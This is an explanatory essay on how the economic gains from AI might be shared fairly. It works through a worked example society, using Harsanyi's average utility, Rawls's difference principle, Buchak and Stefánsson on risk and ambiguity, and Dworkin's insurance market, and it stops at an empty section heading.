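# What distribution of AI's gains would people choose before knowing their own position?

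## What is being shared, and what does choosing before knowing your position mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make a society much richer and still leave some of its members poorer than before. How such a society should divide its income is a question of distributive justice. One way to answer it is to imagine that people must agree on a rule for dividing income before any of them learns whether they will gain or lose from AI. Nobody could then tilt the rule in their own favour, because nobody would know which rule would benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both built theories of justice on a choice of this kind, but they disagreed about what people would choose.

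### How AI can make a country richer and some people poorer

AI changes both what people's work is worth and what the owners of firms earn. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models the effect on pay by dividing workers into three groups. Some do work that AI can do instead, such as customer service, translation or routine coding. Some, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and could also work elsewhere. The rest, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. An employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, so as AI becomes more productive and its price falls, the pay of replaceable workers falls too. AI firms and other employers compete to hire the people who build AI, whose pay grows faster than total output. The pay of doctors and teachers grows exactly in line with output.

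In one case that Jackson and Kanik plot, the three groups are equally large, matter equally to production and earn the same at the start, and only builders can make AI. The ratio of a builder's wage to a replaceable worker's wage then equals the number of replaceable workers whose tasks one builder's AI can do. When that number is four, their equations imply that total output is about 16% higher than at the start. Builders earn 86% more, doctors and teachers 16% more, and replaceable workers 54% less. A tax of about 29% on builders' pay would restore the replaceable workers' old wage and still leave builders 32% better off than before AI.

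Replaceable workers in this model always find some job, at lower pay. Their pay falls for as long as AI improves, unless they can help to build AI, in which case it eventually stops falling and rises again with output. Actual workers can also lose their jobs outright, or fail to get a first one. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2026) pointed to some evidence that AI has already made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. But he also cited an experiment in which professionals who used AI for writing tasks finished 40% faster and did work of 18% higher quality, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. AI that helps weaker workers catch up would narrow the gaps in pay.

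Profits are the other channel. When an AI system takes over a task, the money that used to pay a wage becomes revenue for the AI supplier and savings for the employer. Competition among suppliers passes much of that money on to customers as lower prices, while a dominant supplier can keep more of it. An AI windfall is the very large profit that a firm could earn only with a transformative advance in AI. Who receives these profits depends on who owns the firms, and ownership is very uneven. By Barr's figures, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews research showing that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but that mostly the larger firms gained.

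The average wage can rise even as workers' share of national income falls, because it equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If the share falls by 5% while output per worker rises by 10%, the average wage rises by 4.5%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a calibrated model in which 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, and lowers labour's share by about 1%. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output so much. They assume competitive markets. Where the share falls because firms use market power, they expect wages to fall too. The average wage can also rise while a large minority of workers loses badly, as the replaceable workers do in Jackson and Kanik's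 model.

### Figures for late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest share in a series that goes back to 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a share of 63.9% for early 2000, and notes that corporate profits rose 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

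A second measure is workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in producing the country's output. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two measures are defined differently, so the gap between their percentages does not show a fall from one quarter to the next.

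AI can explain only part of this decline, perhaps a small part. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the labour share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop came before companies could use today's AI systems. Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

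Investors expect much larger effects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). These values change quickly, and *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November (Parekh, 2026), put Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion. Share prices reflect profits that may come later and can't be distributed yet.

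### Before and after, floors and caps

Economists use *ex ante* and *ex post* to mean before and after people learn how things turned out for them. A homeowner buys fire insurance ex ante. Neighbours who collect money for a family whose house has burnt down act ex post, and their help depends on goodwill because they already know their own houses are standing. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning use the same terms for policy action before or after AI concentrates wealth. They warn that by the time redistribution becomes necessary, the people who control AI may have enough power to escape taxes. That is a practical reason to settle on a rule early, even if nobody cares whether the rule is fair.

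A veil of ignorance is a stricter condition than choosing ex ante, because people must choose a rule for a society without knowing their own place in it. Most people alive today would be choosing before most of AI's effects occur, but they already know something about their position. A translator and a machine-learning engineer have a fair idea which of them has more to fear, and a household with shares in AI firms knows that it has them. If the two workers voted on a sharing rule tomorrow, each could vote for the one that suited their occupation. Behind a veil, they would know what life would be like for a translator and for an engineer under each rule, but not which life was theirs.

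Many sharing rules include a floor or a cap. A floor is an income below which a society lets nobody fall. A cap is an income or profit above which nobody may keep more. People with high incomes usually pay for a floor, so it reduces top incomes without setting a maximum. A cap sets a maximum even when everybody at the bottom is secure.

### What the chooser does not know

The phrase "without knowing how things will turn out" conflates three kinds of ignorance, and a person could have any one without the others.

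A veil of ignorance keeps people from knowing their own position, but they could still know everything else. Someone could be certain that AI will displace 20 of every 100 people but have no idea which 20, like a lottery ticket holder who knows the odds.

With AI, the odds are also unknown, since no one can say with confidence whether it will displace 2 people in 100 or 40. Barr called it impossible to predict whether his hopeful or his worrying scenario was more likely, and Huang and Manning treat 15% of people losing their jobs or some of their pay as one possibility among several. A choice of this kind resembles betting on the colour of a ball from a bag without knowing the mix of colours. Many people prefer to bet on known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and this preference could lead them to want a higher floor than they would choose if they knew the odds. Whether a fair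 chooser should know the odds is one of the points on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagree.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews forecasts for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a large share of the cognitive work people are paid for. The forecasts range from modest productivity gains to explosive growth, and wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on each economist's assumptions. This matters for any floor fixed in money. A floor of 50 is half of an average income of 100 but only a twentieth of an average income of 1,000, and if the average is 45, the society cannot pay for it. People choosing without knowing the size of the gains might therefore prefer to define the floor as a fraction of average income.

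### The example society

An invented society of 100 people illustrates the choice. Before AI, each person earned 50, which can be read as $50,000 a year. AI then displaces 20 people from their jobs, raises the pay of 70 others and makes the remaining 10 rich as owners of AI firms. The society can adopt one of four rules, which apply to all income, not only the gains from AI.

| Rule | 20 displaced people | 70 workers | 10 owners | Average income |
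|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 80 | 400 | 100 |
| Floor | 50 | 80 | 290 | 95 |
| Highest floor | 60 | 65 | 125 | 70 |
| Equal shares | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The numbers reproduce the pattern that Autor and Kausik describe, but they are not a forecast. With no sharing, the 90 people who are not owners go from receiving 90% of total income to 60%, while their average income rises from 50 to about 67. Twenty of them still lose more than half of their income.

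Average income falls from each row to the next because the example assumes that sharing weakens incentives. If the society takes more from high earners, they have less reason to work, invest and start firms, so there is less to share. Under the Floor rule, the owners together receive 1,100 less than they would with no sharing and the displaced people receive 600 more, so total income is 500 lower.

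That assumption matters a great deal. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on wages does not reduce output, because everyone works the same amount whatever the tax. If the same were true in the example society, equal shares would give every person 100, and any case for letting the owners keep more would need a reason other than incentives. The table assumes large losses to make the effect of each step towards equality easy to see, and real losses could be much smaller.

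None of the four rules contains a cap. The owners receive 290 under the Floor rule because they pay for the floor.

Suppose that a person must pick one of these rules knowing everything in the table except which of the 100 places will be theirs. Every place is equally likely, so the person has a 20 in 100 chance of being displaced, a 70 in 100 chance of being a worker and a 10 in 100 chance of being an owner. The choice is final, and the person will live on the resulting income for good. Readers may want to choose a rule on those terms and write it down before reading on.

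## What do the main theories say people would choose?

Anyone choosing a rule for the example society must decide how much the 20 worst places should count. Harsanyi thought a rational person would weigh all 100 places equally and choose the society with the highest average well-being. Rawls thought people would refuse to rely on the odds and would make the worst place as good as possible. Two more recent philosophers, Lara Buchak and H. Orri Stefánsson, start from the same kind of choice but reach different conclusions from Harsanyi and Rawls.

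### Harsanyi's argument for average well-being

Harsanyi first made his argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and extended it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It begins by separating personal preferences from moral judgements. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi gave the example of a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism. This is only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he compared the two systems without knowing his position in either.

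Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of taking anyone's place. In a society of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being the best-off person and the same chance of being the worst-off. Harsanyi made the chances equal because someone with no information has no reason to think one place more likely than another, and because equal chances express the moral idea that everyone's interests count the same.

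Next, he assumes that the chooser follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and it is measured from the person's choices between gambles. If an income of 20 has a utility of 0 and an income of 400 has a utility of 1, then a person who is indifferent between 80 for certain and a 46% chance of 400 (with 20 otherwise) has a utility of 0.46 for 80. Someone who cared only about the average payout would accept a 16% chance, and a very cautious person might insist on 80%. The theory has a few axioms, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who satisfies them all chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

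The conclusion follows by arithmetic. If the n places have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility of living in that society is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

and this is the average utility of its members. A self-interested person behind the veil therefore ranks societies exactly as an impartial utilitarian would.

People also differ in what they want, so the chooser has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their income. Rawls doubted that adding up the resulting utilities means anything, because each one depends on a different person's aims and the chooser seems to have no aims of their own. Harsanyi replied that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would want what that person wants. He added that parents, voters and officials compare people's gains all the time. The calculations below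 assume that everyone values money in the same way, which avoids the problem.

Harsanyi's 1955 article also contains a theorem that doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an unusually plain proof of it. If individuals and the moral judge all follow expected utility theory, and any prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, then moral value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Impartiality makes the weights equal. Someone who cares about equality in how things turn out may reject the second assumption. For example, one coin toss might decide whether Ann and Bob both keep their jobs or both lose them, and another might decide which one of them keeps a job. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so the assumption makes the two prospects equally good, even though only the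 first toss leaves Ann and Bob equal.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that utility in this technical sense may not measure well-being. If people are cautious about risks to their well-being, their utility rises more slowly than their well-being, and adding up utilities gives extra weight to those who are badly off. To get average *well-being* out of the theorems, Harsanyi needs people to be indifferent between a moderate level of well-being for certain and a double-or-nothing gamble on it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, but think an indirect defence may work. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure of welfare.

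Rawls made the related objection that these utilities record people's attitudes to gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi thought Rawls was confusing those attitudes with how much people value the outcomes, which their gambling choices are evidence of. A man who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. His willingness to gamble shows how badly he needs the larger sum, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with counting that need.

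### What average utility implies for the example society

An extra 10 means much more to someone living on 20 than to someone living on 400. A common way to represent this is to use the logarithm of income as utility, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If utility instead rose in proportion to income, the chooser would pick No sharing, which has the highest average income, at 100.

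The certainty equivalent converts expected utility back into money, as the sure income a person would accept in place of a gamble. Under No sharing, expected utility is 0.2 × ln 20 + 0.7 × ln 80 + 0.1 × ln 400, or about 4.266, which is the logarithm of 71. A person with these preferences would accept a certain 71 in place of a random position in that society. The same calculation gives 83 for the Floor rule, 68 for the Highest floor and 55 for Equal shares. The Floor rule ranks first although its average income is 5 lower than under No sharing, because 30 more for each displaced person adds more expected utility than 110 less for each owner removes.

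Some people are more cautious than this. Economists often write utility as x^(1−g)/(1−g), where x is income and g is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A coefficient of 0 means that only average income matters, and a coefficient of 1 means that utility is the logarithm of income. The table gives certainty equivalents for several coefficients, with the best rule in each row in bold. The last row shows the lowest income under each rule.

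| Coefficient | No sharing | Floor | Highest floor | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average income) | **100** | 95 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 71 | **83** | 68 | 55 |
| 2 | 53 | **76** | 67 | 55 |
| 10 | 24 | 59 | **64** | 55 |
| Lowest income only | 20 | 50 | **60** | 55 |

An average-utility chooser prefers the Floor rule if their coefficient of risk aversion is between about 0.26 and 6.1. Below that range they prefer No sharing, and above it they prefer the Highest floor. Someone with a coefficient of 6.1 is very cautious and would rather have 57 for certain than a 50–50 gamble between 50 and 100, whereas someone with logarithmic utility would need 71. So an average-utility chooser can want a substantial floor without being especially cautious, but must be extremely cautious to want the highest one.

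All of this depends on the assumed cost of sharing. If sharing cost nothing, any risk-averse chooser would take Equal shares.

As the coefficient of risk aversion grows without limit, the certainty equivalent falls towards the lowest income. Maximizing the lowest income is therefore the extreme case of maximizing average utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a version of utilitarianism that relies only on how people rank outcomes. Rawls, however, did not want his conclusion to depend on how much people dislike risk.

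### Rawls's case for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls asks what principles people would agree on in an "original position" behind the veil. They know general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own talents, wealth or aims (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Rawls thinks they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. For income and wealth, they would adopt the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off as well off as possible. In the example society, this principle selects the Highest floor, where displaced people get 60.

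Rawls's reasoning follows the pattern of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions, but thought it suited the original position because of three unusual features of that choice.

Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance do not know their odds of ending up in any given position. He conceded that a person who had to assign probabilities in complete ignorance could reasonably make them equal. But he denied that these "merely as-if probabilities" justify a gamble, since they reflect no fact about the society. He thought people choosing for their descendants as well as themselves would not risk everything on such numbers. He insisted that this caution is not a matter of temperament, because the veil also hides from people whether they like taking chances.

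He also rejected the idea that gains and losses even out in the long run. They might if a society made many small, independent decisions. His counterexample is a country that removes old tariffs on imported food to help workers in new industries, which may permanently change the relative positions of landed and industrial classes. Like the losers from free trade, a displaced person in the example society suffers one large loss that lasts for life.

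The difference principle also guarantees an acceptable minimum. People who can count on a satisfactory standard of living have little reason to risk it for more. The alternatives could leave some people with lives nobody would accept, even in a society with a high average.

Rawls supports this with an argument about the "strains of commitment". The agreement is final, so people can enter it in good faith only if they could keep it even in the worst position. Someone considering No sharing must ask whether they could live on 20 permanently, while owners have 400, and still uphold the rule. If not, they should not agree to it. Rawls describes the parties as insuring themselves against the worst, but the philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of justice on the insurance people would buy. Critics have doubted that Rawls's agreement can bind anyone, because it is hypothetical.

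These arguments are strong against No sharing but much weaker against the Floor rule, whose worst place pays 50, the same as everybody earned before AI. That is hard to call intolerable, and it is hard to believe that a worker would care little about the difference between 80 and 65. Only one of the three features, the absence of known odds, still applies to a choice between the Floor and the Highest floor.

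### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational in any setting. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having a poor job in New York. Maximin therefore requires you to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

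He found the moral results just as bad. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because that person is worse off. More generally, under this principle any gain to the worst-off person, however slight, outweighs any loss to everyone else. In the example society, maximin ranks Equal shares above the Floor rule because the lowest share is 55 rather than 50, although 80 of the 100 people would have at least 80 under the Floor rule.

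Harsanyi also argued that people can't avoid using probabilities by declining to state them. Someone who chooses between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses acts as if the result they bet on were at least 50% likely. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such a belief. He also turned Rawls's point about descendants around, arguing that anyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestor had voted to give the worst-off too much. If the ancestors chose the Highest floor over the Floor, 80 people in the example society would have that complaint.

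Rawls's reasoning has another gap. Even if he is right that the odds are unknown, people need not choose the Highest floor. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities, and maximin is only one of them. Another, minimax regret, picks the option that makes a person's largest possible regret as small as possible. A displaced person under No sharing has 40 less than under the sharing rule that suits them best. An owner has 110 less under the Floor rule, and the gap is wider still under the two more equal rules. Minimax regret therefore favours No sharing if regret is measured in money, but the Floor if it is measured in logarithms of income.

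Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that the rule for choice under uncertainty and the principle for judging distributions are "two very different things", and that he could defend the principle without the rule. He replied to the medical example that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society and was not meant for a doctor's decision about two patients. In a postscript to his 1975 article, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that a government dividing its health budget must also choose between patients who would benefit most and patients who are most hopelessly ill, and that each group may include hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must affect before the principles of morality change.

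The reply about scale seems weak, but Rawls had a better answer in the rest of his theory. His difference principle governs people's prospects over a whole life, mainly through income and the institutions that distribute it, not the allocation of each dose of medicine. But dividing AI's gains concerns exactly those institutions, so Rawls can't use this answer here, and the example society is a fair test of his view.

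Harsanyi conceded that maximin could serve as a rough guide for practical matters such as income tax, because it doesn't require exact knowledge of anyone's utility. If a maximin study recommended a top tax rate of 50%, he expected the rate that maximizes average utility to be lower, but perhaps not by much. The two theories recommend different distributions in the example society because the last step towards protecting the poorest, giving each displaced person 10 more, lowers average income by 25.

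### Average utility with a floor

One compromise is to make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a set floor. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considered a version that keeps his equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with maximizing average utility subject to a guaranteed minimum. His warnings about intolerable outcomes have little force against this version, since the minimum is there to prevent them.

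He objected instead that the theory gives no way to set the floor or to adjust it as circumstances change. In the example society, the floor rule selects No sharing if the floor is 20 or less, the Floor row if it is above 20 and up to 50, and the Highest floor row if it is above 50 and up to 60. Rawls suspected that people who set the floor by judgement may be relying on the difference principle without noticing, because their verdicts could look just like those of someone who follows it.

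That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete theory, but Rawls needs a similar judgement. His case against average utility depends on some outcomes being intolerable, so he has to say roughly where those begin. People who can do that can also set a floor. Experimenters have tested in the laboratory whether people would then stop at the floor or go on to maximise it.

### Buchak's intermediate view

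In 2017, Buchak proposed a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Her chooser knows the odds, as Harsanyi's does, but may rationally give extra weight to the worse outcomes instead of considering only the average. This caution is separate from the fact that an extra dollar matters less to the rich.

Her method starts with the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square that chance, so that an 80% chance of at least 80 counts as 64%, and the 10% chance of being an owner counts as only 1%. Applied directly to income, this gives No sharing a value of 20 + 0.8² × 60 + 0.1² × 320, or about 62. The Floor rule comes to about 71, the Highest floor to 64 and Equal shares to 55. Raising the chance to a power slightly above four, instead of squaring it, would put the Highest floor first.

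*Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) recounts Buchak's argument that everyone behind the veil should be cautious, which starts from cases in which one person chooses for another. If a stranger needs one of two treatments and you can't ask how they feel about risk, you should generally pick the less risky one, within reason. Choosing a rule for a whole society similarly imposes risks on people whose attitudes nobody knows. Buchak therefore gives more weight to benefits to the worse-off, as Rawls wanted, but always gives some weight to benefits to the best-off. This avoids Harsanyi's complaint that trivial gains to the worst-off outweigh everything else under Rawls's rule. Harsanyi could still reply that people who prefer to take chances have a grievance when others impose the most cautious reasonable attitude on them.

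### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

Stefánsson extends Buchak's argument by dropping the assumption of known odds. His example has two coins, one known to be fair and one that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. A $10 bet on heads has the same expected payoff with either coin, but an ambiguity-averse person would pay more to bet on the fair one. Experimenters have found this preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and business executives.

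He argues that ambiguity aversion is a kind of risk aversion. Just as a cautious person prefers a guaranteed 50 to an even gamble between 0 and 100, an ambiguity-averse person prefers a known 50% chance to an even gamble between a 0% and a 100% chance. If so, Buchak's principle of choosing cautiously for strangers also applies to unknown odds, and people behind the veil should prefer societies in which their chances are clear.

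Harsanyi's result requires that the chances people had beforehand no longer matter once they know how things turned out. On that view, a patient who dies for lack of a kidney is no worse off for never having had a fair chance of getting one. Stefánsson shows that people who think this way, and who meet his other conditions of rationality, can't be ambiguity averse. If people behind the veil are ambiguity averse, then the value of one person's life at a given level of well-being depends partly on how others fare. It is greater when everyone shares that level than when half the population is worse off. He calls the resulting theory Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism and regards it as a form of egalitarianism.

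Stefánsson's argument depends on the claim that ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Some theorists think it is a mistake, and others, he notes, accept it in private decisions but not in judgements about a whole society. He allows that committed utilitarians could reject his description of the people behind the veil, or stop trusting veil arguments because such small changes in the set-up alter the answer.

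In 1975 Harsanyi counted "robots and computers truly competitive with humans" among the developments that would make the choice of a moral code a practical matter. With AI the odds are unknown, because giving people an equal chance of being anyone does not tell them how many of the 100 places are bad. Suppose that 10 people are owners, that either 2 or 40 are displaced, and that the rest are workers. Owners still give up 11 for every 6 that reaches the displaced. With logarithmic utility, No sharing is worth 91 if AI displaces 2 people and 54 if it displaces 40, while the Floor rule is worth 93 and 72.

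Harsanyi's chooser would treat the two cases as equally likely and arrive at about 70 for No sharing and 82 for the Floor, almost the same as when 20 displacements were certain, so not knowing the odds makes hardly any difference. An ambiguity-averse chooser gives more weight to the case with 40 displaced people, in which the floor is worth 18 more than No sharing instead of 2, and so has a stronger reason to want a floor. But each owner would pay 220 for the floor in that case, twice as much as with 20 people displaced, so people who choose it to protect themselves against unknown odds have to agree to it without knowing what it will cost.

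## What insurance against losing out to AI would people buy on equal terms?

When people buy insurance, they choose a level of protection and its price together. Dworkin thought we could use such choices to work out how much a society owes to people who lose out through bad luck. He asked what insurance people would buy if it were available to everyone on equal terms, before anyone knew who would need it. With AI, the bad luck is having skills that it makes worthless.

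### Dworkin's imaginary insurance market

Dworkin wanted people to live with the results of their choices, but not with the full results of bad luck. In a lecture excerpted as *A Theory of Equality*, he said that a government can't achieve this by collecting and redistributing all the money every year, because decisions about education, investment and leisure would become pointless. It can't simply accept what the market produces either, because people without marketable talents would suffer through no fault of their own.

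Dworkin's solution starts with people shipwrecked on a desert island, who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources until nobody would rather have someone else's share (Brown 2010, *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*). Some of them will later earn much more than others, so he also lets them insure against turning out to have little earning power.

*Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr, 2022) lists the conditions that make an insurance market fair. Everyone has the same sum to spend on insurance, and every insurer offers everyone the same policies on the same terms. People know the average risk but not their own. If they knew their own risk, those most likely to claim would buy the most cover, and insurers would go bankrupt or stop selling it. Buyers and insurers also have nearly perfect information about what each policy costs and does.

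Real markets do not meet these conditions, so Dworkin reasons from a simpler case. Suppose a disabling disease strikes people at random after forty, and everyone is still under forty. A fair community would let its members buy cover at market rates and would accept that some bought more than others. Williams explains in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, by Williams and Otsuka, how Dworkin extends this to a case where everyone already knows who will fall ill. No insurer will cover those people, but Dworkin thinks the community still owes them the cover that people would typically have bought if they had all faced the same risk. The government would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out the cover.

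Dworkin expected people to insure their income with premiums that take a rising share of what they earn, which amounts to a progressive income tax. A payout would fill the gap between the insured income and the most a person *could* earn, so nobody could claim by choosing to earn less. He thought people would on average insure for a decent standard of living, though for less than the average income. In 1981 he put this insured income well above the income levels at which Britain and the United States paid benefits. According to Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004), he proposed the same test for health care, asking what insurance people would buy if they knew what very good doctors know about risks and costs.

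### What the buyers know about themselves

Dworkin's buyers know their own aims and attitudes to risk, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil. Markovits (2003) explains in *How Much Redistribution Should There Be?* that they also know their abilities and are ignorant only of the wage those abilities will earn. A cautious person and a gambler can therefore buy different policies without either making a mistake. Dworkin wanted people to decide for themselves which risks are worth insuring against.

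Robert Miller, reviewing Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* in First Things, argues that this combination of knowledge and ignorance is incoherent. He says buyers must know the price of other goods to decide how much to spend on insurance, and if they know what people pay for services, they know what their own services are worth. The objection has less force with AI, because someone can know what translators earn today without knowing what they will earn in ten years, and only the later wage has to be unknown. But translators already have more reason to worry than plumbers, and buyers in the thought experiment must not know that either.

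### One worker's purchase

Suppose a worker earns 80, or 20 if AI displaces her, and the risk of displacement is 20%. These are the incomes of workers and displaced people in the example society under No sharing, but she cannot become an owner. Each unit of cover costs her a premium of p whether or not AI displaces her, and pays her 1 if it does. With c units, she has 80 − pc if she keeps her job and 20 + (1 − p)c if she loses it.

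If her utility is the logarithm of income, an extra unit of income adds utility of 1 divided by her income. She should buy cover until the expected benefit of one more unit, on the left, equals its expected cost, on the right:

0.2 × (1 − p) / (20 + (1 − p)c) = 0.8 × p / (80 − pc)

| Price per unit | Cover she buys | Income if displaced | Income if not | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
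| 0.20 | 60 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 41 | 71 | 64 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 20 | 80 | 61 |

A price of 0.20 per unit of cover is fair because the insurer expects to pay out what it takes in. At that price she insures the whole loss of 60 for a premium of 12 and has 68 whether or not the loss happens. If the price is 0.30, she buys about 30 units and bears the rest of the loss herself. The extra 0.10 might cover running costs or the output lost when insured people work less.

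At that price a displaced worker ends up with 30 less than a colleague who was merely luckier. Otsuka thinks equality still requires giving her more, because nobody offered her full cover at a reasonable price. Williams replies that people are entitled to decide how much risk to carry. He compares compulsory full cover to an auctioneer who sells land only in stadium-sized lots when some bidders want a tennis court. Full cover at 0.30 would leave the worker with 62 in every case, and she values the policy she chose at about 64. Making everyone equal afterwards would therefore impose a policy she would have turned down.

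Her premium is the same whether or not she keeps her job. If she also had some chance of becoming an owner, she would rather pay the premium as an owner, because an extra unit of income is worth only a fifth as much to her at an income of 400 as at 80. That supports Dworkin's prediction that premiums would rise with income. The Floor rule works like such a policy, with the owners paying the whole premium.

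### Why people would not insure against failing to be rich

Under No sharing in the example society, 90 of 100 people fail to become owners, so the fair price of cover against that outcome would be 0.90 per unit. If costs add half to the price, as they do when the worker pays 0.30 instead of 0.20, each unit costs 1.35 and pays out 1, so nobody would buy it. Cover can sell at a large markup only if the loss is rare.

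At exactly 0.90, a cautious person would buy this cover too, but it would leave everyone with only the average income of 100, since raising everyone to 400 would cost each person 300. Markovits points out that no insurer can guarantee more than the average, because insurance moves money around without creating any.

On his account, even insuring for average earnings is a bad bargain. A policy that guarantees the average must collect everything a talented person could earn above it, so that person has to work flat out at their best-paid job, even if they hate it. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented. Markovits illustrates it with American wages in 1999, when the mean was about $38,000. Someone who insured for three-quarters of the mean and turned out to be able to earn $1 million would owe about $500,000 a year. Fewer than 1 job in 200 would pay enough to cover that premium and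 leave the insured wage. Markovits concludes that people would insure for less than three-quarters of the mean, and for less still when a few very high earners pull the mean further above the typical wage.

If premiums depend on what people actually earn, as Dworkin preferred, no one has to take the highest-paying work they can do just to pay them. But people may then choose to earn less, and the premium rate would have to rise to fund the same payouts.

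Both arguments concern income from work. Much of the gain from AI may reach people as profits, and a shareholder can pay a premium out of dividends while doing any job or none. So the slavery of the talented is a poor reason to keep the floor low when an AI windfall funds it. The remaining reason to keep it low is that heavy premiums on profits might discourage investment. Dworkin accepted that his procedure would require radical redistribution if he had misjudged what people would buy.

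### Would people want jobs as well as money?

Parr applies Dworkin's test to workers whom machines replace. He first considers Rawls's difference principle, and finds that it often doesn't settle what a government should do. Rawls measures how well off people are by "primary goods", the all-purpose means that any reasonable person wants. They include income and wealth, but also positions of authority and responsibility. Suppose that a government can afford either more retraining, which gives people a better chance of a position, or higher unemployment benefits, which give them more income. Even if the government knew exactly what effects each policy would have, it couldn't work out which does more for the worst-off without deciding how much a position is worth in income.

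The philosopher Martin O'Neill has suggested letting voters set the weights. Parr replies that what justice requires would then depend on voters' factual mistakes. If the government corrects for those mistakes by working out how people would have voted without them, it comes close to applying the insurance test.

Parr also thinks that a government should not favour employment on the ground that a working life is better, because reasonable people disagree about that. But it can provide what people would have bought for their own reasons. Most people work mainly for the income, so they would first buy cash benefits. Nearly all of them also value the skills they practise, their colleagues and the standing a job brings, and cash replaces none of these. Parr therefore expects most buyers to want retraining and policies that create new jobs, and thinks a basic income would be popular too.

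*Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022) argues that societies can embrace automation if they create new opportunities for the workers it displaces. According to the paper, probably few people would pay for insurance in the form of a tax on automation, which protects jobs by slowing automation. The premium would include all the benefits that society gave up, so the paper predicts that people would accept the tax only if automation were much faster than it was in 2022.

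Parr cites accounts by unemployed people and by those who have returned to a job as evidence that people value work. These show that people miss working, but not how much income they would give up beforehand for a better chance of working again. Parr also does not estimate the price of effective retraining, which matters because the worker above halves her cover when the price rises from 0.20 to 0.30. He treats the insurance as a minimum, to which a society might add protection for other reasons, such as self-respect.

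### If few jobs remain

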